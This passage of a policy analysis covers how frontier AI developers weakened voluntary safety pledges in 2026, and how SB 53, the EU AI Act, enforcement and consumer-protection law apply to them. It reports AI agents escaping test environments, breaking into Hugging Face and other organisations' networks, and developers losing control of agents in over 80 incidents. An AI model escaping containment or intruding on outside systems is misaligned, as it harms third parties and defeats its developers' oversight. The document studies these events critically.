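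Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached the next level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The policy could therefore have made the company less honest in assessing risk. The third reason was feasibility. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote that the existing safeguards had taken a lot of effort and that the highest level of security was not yet possible.

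Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge, paused when necessary and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used an existing escape clause to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. The third option was to drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They prefer this option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a pledge it won't follow.

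They also credit Anthropic with keeping every safeguard it already had. A third promise about competitors further persuaded them. Anthropic said it would make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a rival adopts, if it could do so at similar cost.

Their objections are serious, though. Under the pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. If the company had paused, governments and the public would have had strong evidence that it thought the danger was real. A Risk Report in which the company describes a high risk and then defends going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies might also retreat from their pledges without publishing similar reports.

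Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, although the escape clause had always made it conditional. Williams and Freund report that some of these people have lost trust in the company's commitments and may doubt the new ones as well, but they don't estimate how many. Williams and Freund themselves were less worried than others about losing the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

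The choice between three options is too narrow, as their own suggestions show. Anthropic could have dropped the unconditional pause and still made promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. They also point out that a company that blames competition ought to campaign harder for strong regulation, and that Anthropic has done less of this than its own argument calls for.

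### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

**OpenAI** rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Zhu counted 30 commitments that the company weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, 2 that it strengthened and 10 that it added. In the earlier version, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models. In the new one, outside evaluation appears only as an option for OpenAI, and none of the 12 changelog items mentions this change. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

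**Google DeepMind** has weakened some commitments and strengthened others. In 2025 it revised its threshold for models that speed up AI research, removing the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress and leaving only "substantial acceleration" compared with historical rates. In its announcement, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". A smaller revision in 2026 strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and the framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Even so, a reviewer for the institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

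**Meta** added more commitments than any other company, with 57 new ones in its 2026 revision. It also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened or removed 11. The institute's reviewers praised the revision's more detailed treatment of how models could cause harm, but criticised Meta for keeping its thresholds undisclosed, giving its board no power over releases and backing away from its pause pledge.

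**xAI** softened its framework in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that it changed several promises from what the company "would" do to what it "may" do. xAI made small changes that December, just before SB 53 took effect, and most of them strengthened the framework. In June 2026 it weakened 24 commitments. Zhu found no published explanation for any of these revisions. SB 53 requires companies it covers to justify material changes, but doesn't define "material". The lack of a published explanation in June may have breached that duty, depending on whether xAI uses this framework to comply with the law and whether the changes count as material.

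These companies also took different positions on the EU's Code of Practice when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta must therefore show another way that it meets the act's duties.

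Meta expanded its framework after refusing to sign the Code, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weakened their pause pledges despite signing it. Signatories must send the AI Office every framework update within five business days, with a changelog, but the Code doesn't prevent them from withdrawing voluntary promises that go beyond its requirements.

By the summer of 2026, the leading companies had started to talk about pausing together. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each proposal required several companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

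### Fuller frameworks with weaker promises

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally over the same period. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

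Zhu's counts show both halves of this finding. He collected every available version of the frameworks that 12 developers had published since the Seoul summit, and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven of those developers. He counted a change if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

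| Revisions | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 1 January 2026** | **113** | **32** | **52** |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, three revisions in 2025 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| **Since 1 January 2026** | **117** | **45** | **121** |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
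| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or moved it about three quarters of the time. That share was 78 percent before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent afterwards, so the law's arrival did not coincide with a surge in weakening. New commitments rose from 26 percent of all changes in the earlier revisions to 43 percent in the later ones. Meta made nearly half of the later additions, and without it the later share is 32 percent.

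The counts weight every commitment equally, although losing a pause pledge matters more than losing an item from a list. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. When a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted the change as weakening. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the overall share of weakening from 75 to 70 percent. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company can simplify its public documents while tightening its internal practice, or do the reverse.

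Companies also explained their changes poorly. Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation, such as a changelog or blog post, but these explanations left out 30 percent of the changes and mentioned another 34 percent only in general terms. Anthropic normally publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it didn't for version 3.0, its largest revision. The announcement for that version omitted 27 of its 86 changes and mentioned 31 only vaguely. It didn't mention, for example, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

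The companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the commitments they had weakened, compared with 52 percent of those they had strengthened. Zhu does not conclude that this was deliberate, since the people who write changelogs may be most interested in describing what is new.

SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, but not to list what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. He also found that unclear explanations became slightly more common after SB 53 took effect, rising from 60 to 67 percent of changes. This is weak evidence about the rule, because more than a third of the later changes come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, which isn't the document the company uses to comply with SB 53.

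### Did the laws cause the retreat?

The dates count against the simplest version of this claim. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace the broader escape clause to the second version, released in October 2024, 11 months before SB 53 became law. That version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's competitor clause and xAI's softer wording also predate the law.

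Competition explains why companies added clauses about their rivals more directly than anticipation of a law does. Companies can act in anticipation of a law, as European firms did before their reporting duty began, and by October 2024 the EU had adopted the AI Act and California had nearly enacted SB 1047. But expecting a law would not obviously lead companies to add clauses about rivals in particular.

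The companies' stated reasons support the same conclusion. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", blaming the lack of a strong law rather than the arrival of a weak one. Anthropic likewise wrote that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant developers, perhaps through national regulation. But a company has an interest in blaming its rivals, because admitting that it feared a fine would look worse. Still, LinkedIn cited auditing difficulties when it cut its commitments on disinformation, so companies don't always avoid that kind of explanation.

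Anthropic's use of two documents is further evidence against the theory that companies promise less to avoid fines. By February 2026, the company was already using a separate compliance framework to satisfy SB 53. The pause pledge was in the other document, so dropping it did little to reduce the risk of penalties for breaking the framework. Anthropic could still be penalized under SB 53's rule against misleading statements, which applies wherever a company makes them.

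The law may have made the retreat easier in less direct ways. No American statute requires a pause, so nothing stopped a company from withdrawing that promise. If customers and officials now take legal compliance as a sign of responsibility, a demanding voluntary pledge may also do less for a company's reputation, just as charitable giving did less for the reputations of Indian companies. Nobody has yet produced evidence that this happened at an AI developer.

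Several kinds of evidence would implicate the law more directly:

- Internal emails or testimony might show lawyers advising a company to drop or blur a promise because of possible penalties.
- A company might cite the expiry clause in the 2023 White House commitments.
- Developers covered by SB 53 might weaken their promises more than similar developers that it doesn't cover.
- Promises might become vaguer in the documents that a state can enforce while staying firm in voluntary ones.
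- Wording might change shortly before a new check begins, such as the Illinois audits in 2028.

California may soon provide another test. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state must make early. If California asked for more detail and companies responded by promising less, the link between the law and weaker pledges would be much clearer.

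The law is more likely to have caused the additions. Companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, the institute linked the two, and Meta, which had more to add than Anthropic or OpenAI, added the most. This fits what the collective-action account predicts about promises, but it isn't yet evidence about conduct. The law may also have contributed to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents largely match what SB 53 requires in confidential summaries to the state and what the EU's Code requires in reports to the AI Office. A company that has to gather this information for officials can publish a version of it with little extra work.

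Companies still showed restraint after pledges were weakened. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, less than two months after dropping its pause pledge. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, after the model reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks. Neither company was under a legal order to do so. Two cases can't show how often a company went ahead when its old policy would have required it to stop, but they are a reason not to judge conduct by the text of a pledge.

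### New pledges, and a request for stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a letter to Governor Newsom, it warned about what rules meant for large firms would cost smaller ones. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to make the law stricter, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

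The incident may have sped up this request, but OpenAI had begun to support binding rules earlier. By June it had published a blueprint for a federal framework that included third-party audits and evaluations for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on unstated prerequisites.

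The August request might hamper OpenAI's rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers, because newer companies would have to pay for monitoring tools, specialist staff and review committees. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but young ones often couldn't. Kimura also accepted that the rules might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between that and their favouring established developers.

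SB 53 as it stands would not keep out start-ups, because its heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue. It would mostly affect OpenAI's large competitors. OpenAI had already accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" in tightening its own security, so a legal duty would impose similar costs and delays on them. A company could ask for such a rule either to be careful without falling behind or to slow its rivals down, and the request alone doesn't show which motive was stronger.

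New voluntary offers followed in September. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI backed a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require embedded evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that competitors, including Chinese ones, should test each other's models.

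Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. They would need common standards of measurement, a way to tell others about failed tests, and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Its four points are internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and none of them is a promise to pause. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside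 parties are to assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation while noting that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

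The Joint Commitment is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies stop making promises once a law covers the subject. After three states had legislated, the companies pledged independent audits, which California had removed from SB 53 and Illinois will not require until 2028. Public alarm about that summer's security incidents seems a more likely motive than heading off a federal statute, the motive suggested by the theory of pre-emption, because Trump already opposed such a statute and Congress was at an impasse. If a signatory skips its audit before 2028, neither the Joint Commitment nor any of the three state laws provides a penalty for the omission itself, unless the company has also written the audit into its legal framework.

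## What enforcement has shown so far

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine against a frontier developer under California's SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California had sued the company under older laws, and the European Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The year's most forceful intervention, which took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days, relied on export controls.

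### A dispute over OpenAI's own wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect saying that it might be able to help someone do significant harm. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

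The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. That would violate SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model, saying the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy.

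If the safeguards were indeed missing, whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what its framework means and on what the model can do.

| | High cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards | The model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has long-range autonomy** | Breach | Breach |
| **The model lacks it** | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both what the relevant documents say and what the model can do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. To assess the model, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

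SB 53 sets no safeguards itself, so the law holds a company to the wording of its own framework. A judge would have to decide what the sentence in OpenAI's framework required, much as in a contract dispute. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it is not settled whether they would read a safety framework the same way. The act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but it covers only statements and would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

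OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release, as SB 53 allows. The Midas Project similarly argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Unless the state brings a case, OpenAI can keep using its own reading.

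This episode is modest evidence that mandatory disclosure helps outsiders, since a small group could compare the framework with the safety report and make a specific accusation within days of the release. But OpenAI had published a framework voluntarily since 2023, so the group could have made the same comparison without SB 53. The law added the possibility of a penalty. Other companies' lawyers may have noticed that vague wording gave OpenAI a defence, which would strengthen the incentive to promise less.

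In September the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle because it mainly concerns whether a document exists, although a company can still dispute when it was due or whether another report contains the same information.

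### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

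California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the state said this incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The definition has four parts, and comparing each with the publicly known facts suggests why.

| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face incident compares |
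|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident | No known harm close to this scale |
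| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Someone who thinks OpenAI had to report the incident could rely on the last row, because the company was testing its models' hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive OpenAI. But for that row to apply, the agents must also have deceived the company, not just got past its barriers, and have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A LawAI commentary concludes that whether the incident was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law "seems far from clear". The state's position is therefore defensible, though probably not the only possible one.

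Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident late in SB 53's passage by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Bodily injury is an especially poor test for hacking, which usually harms data and services. Requiring injury also means that officials can miss the most useful warnings. When a company loses control of a model and nobody is hurt, others can learn from the failure before a worse one happens.

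Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, reported that SB 53 failed to cover other incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic's and Meta's systems had entered other organisations' networks, and OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' unwanted activity.

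OpenAI later acknowledged to Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, the company had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals may not count the same kind of event, but if they are roughly comparable, the public had heard about no more than a third of the cases.

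State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. A spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By early September, California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety laws. Wiener and lawmakers from the other two states still asked the leading AI companies that month to form a voluntary industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

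### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53.

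California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about all of this. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

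Pusateri's objection has some merit, since other developers' models also broke into outside systems. Bonta had told an audience in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*), but the state's suit names only OpenAI. In November, campaign groups brought a private suit against five developers under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

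No court has ruled on the state's allegations, but the suit shows that Californian law can still reach conduct that SB 53 leaves out. A company that treated SB 53's $1 million cap as the limit of its liability to the state would have badly underestimated its risk.

It also shows how hard it is to get information from a company after something goes wrong. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

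### The European Commission's first test

In Europe, OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. LawAI, which notes this report, argues that the AI Act covered the incident but might not cover future ones. The report is a point in favour of the European law, because officials learned of a serious failure through a regulatory channel that did not operate in California.

In October, about two months after it gained its enforcement powers, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for more information about lab incidents, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first enforcement test of the rules.

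On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers already disagreed in October about what the law covers (Constantin, 2026, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

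Both sides have a reasonable argument. Developers need to test dangerous abilities before release, and they might test less if the law punished every test that went wrong. But an exemption for research makes most sense while the research stays in the laboratory. The intrusion at Hugging Face would have been the same if the models that caused it had been on sale. If the exemption protects the companies, the AI Office's powers to inspect and fine will matter much less before a model's release, which is when each of these incidents occurred.

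### When a voluntary request has force behind it

The federal government has no frontier safety statute, but in 2026 it had more direct influence over model releases than any state. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

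On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According to Lawfare's analysis, these practices amount to a licensing system.

A company might take a voluntary request seriously because of the risk of being ordered to withdraw its best models. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $2.6 billion in 19 days. If withdrawing its best models for that long would cost it a tenth of this, or $260 million, then even a 1 percent chance of such an order would cost it $2.6 million on average, more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Giving officials early access could easily cost less.

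This arrangement falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding safety obligation. No statute requires a company to offer early access, but a company that refuses may fear that officials will use a different power against it. The June order changed what Anthropic sold, but it is much harder to tell whether it made anyone safer, because outsiders don't know what a model must do to satisfy the government. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

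The White House's Joint Commitment of September is closer to an ordinary pledge, and the companies helped write it. Duball, citing Semafor, reports that Mark Zuckerberg circulated a draft before President Trump met the companies' leaders. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

### How large the penalties are

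For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalties differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About ten and a half minutes |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $3 million for each later violation | About 32 minutes |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Less than two seconds |
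| European Union, AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, here $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

A one-in-1,500 chance of the full European fine would cost this company as much on average as a certain $1 million fine in California.

The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest penalty per violation but might produce the largest total in California, depending on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities that the state has sued, the total would be $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion per entity. OpenAI might also have to return money to customers and surrender profits.

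These figures are maximums, and nobody yet knows how often authorities will impose fines or how large they will be. Companies also risk more than fines. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could slow its research, and a public finding that it had broken its own safety plan could drive away customers. India's rule on social spending raised companies' spending even though its fines were trivial. If SB 53 has made large developers more careful, fear of its fines is probably not the main reason.

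### Can anyone check?

Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance. This year's events largely support that objection. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the relevant texts were public, but they couldn't repeat OpenAI's tests of the model's autonomy or check for unpublished safeguards. The state learned of the 80 incidents after it began investigating a case that OpenAI and Hugging Face had already made public.

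Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Employees who share information may also be fired. Duball, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

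Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who took a concern only to an outside evaluator, because the law does not list evaluators as recipients of such concerns.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue for patience in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. They say policymakers who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

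On this view, SB 53 is a first step. California must first settle details such as which companies the law covers, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. It must then strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Since finishing their work on the report, three contributors have joined organisations concerned: Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

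Introducing requirements gradually makes sense because few people know how to audit a frontier model. A state that demanded full audits immediately might get poor ones that gave false reassurance. But the plan depends on the early stages producing the evidence that later ones need. The Hugging Face incident was the kind of evidence the law should have collected, but officials decided that the law's reporting rule didn't apply.

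California's treatment of driverless cars shows that a regulator can act faster when it controls access to the market. In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations, and Waymo then withdrew them from highways in its other markets (Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). The department didn't have to prove in court that Waymo had broken its own plan. However, officials can watch a car on a public road more easily than they can watch a company test AI models on its own computers.

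The state could improve its reporting rule well before it has enough auditors. It could require developers to report any loss of control that leads to unauthorised access to someone else's systems, even if no one is hurt. Developers already have much of this information, since OpenAI gave investigators a count of its incidents and notified 100 affected organisations. The rule would still rely on companies to notice when they had lost control, which OpenAI initially failed to do.

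## How published safety promises create legal liability

California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53. Other people with grievances about AI safety can also use older laws to bring several kinds of claim, each of which needs different proof. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may have deceived its customers or defrauded its investors, and the document containing the promise may help an injured person show that the company was careless.

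| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in some states, consumers | The company said something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices |
| Securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important. Investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it |
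| Negligence | People whom the company's product or conduct has harmed | The company owed them reasonable care, did not take it, and so caused the harm |

Securities fraud normally requires a guilty state of mind, but deception and negligence normally do not, so a company can lose a deception or negligence case even if it made its safety promises sincerely.

### Promises to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5, a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy (FTC, 1983), a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it affects what the consumer chooses or does. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. In its guidance on online advertising, the FTC adds that anyone making an objective claim implies that they have a reasonable basis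 for it, so an untested claim can be deceptive in itself.

The best precedents for AI safety pledges come from privacy policies. According to the FTC's 2004 page *Enforcing Privacy Promises*, almost all of the top 100 commercial websites had posted a privacy policy, although no general federal law required it. The agency brought cases against companies that broke their policies. The privacy group EPIC notes that a written promise on a website is enough for such a case, but argues that this power is no substitute for a proper privacy law. The power doesn't cover companies that made no promises and didn't mislead anyone.

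Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, ran an email reminder service for patients and told them that it protected their privacy. In 2001 an employee sent subscribers an email that showed all 669 of their addresses. Lilly settled with the FTC, which treated the privacy claim as false because the company hadn't trained or supervised its staff well enough to make it true. The FTC did not allege that Lilly had meant to reveal the addresses.

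The Nomi Technologies case more closely resembles a broken safety pledge. Nomi tracked shoppers through their phones, and no law required it to let them opt out. Its privacy policy nevertheless promised that they could do so online or in any store using its technology. The online option worked, but the one in stores didn't exist. The FTC charged Nomi with deception in 2015, and the company settled. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that promises outside testing and skips it could be liable even if no law required the testing.

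The Nomi case divided the FTC. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against the case, warning that companies would do only the bare minimum on privacy if the agency punished them for flawed voluntary promises. The think tank ICLE (2017) objects that the FTC never showed that the false statement was material to consumers. In *A Law and Economics Approach to Privacy Policy Misstatements*, Johnson (2016) considers whether the agency should have to weigh costs and benefits in such cases.

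A company may be liable for a misleading main message even if its fine print is accurate. Sears offered customers $10 to install software that tracked nearly everything they did online, and explained the extent of the tracking only in a long licence agreement. The FTC treated this as deceptive in 2009, and *The Death of the Privacy Policy?* (2010) supports that conclusion. Similarly, a developer that tells the public it will pause dangerous work might be unable to rely on an escape clause deep in its safety framework.

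State attorneys general have similar powers, and at least one has used them to challenge a claim about AI. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which Texas alleged was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

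Florida is now trying this approach against a frontier developer. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe and has been adequately tested for safety. Each wilful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000, four times the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety.

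Some of the statements Florida attacks are much easier to test than others. OpenAI's claim that safety is core to its mission is hard to prove false. Its claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, though OpenAI could argue that "helps" doesn't guarantee teens will be safe.

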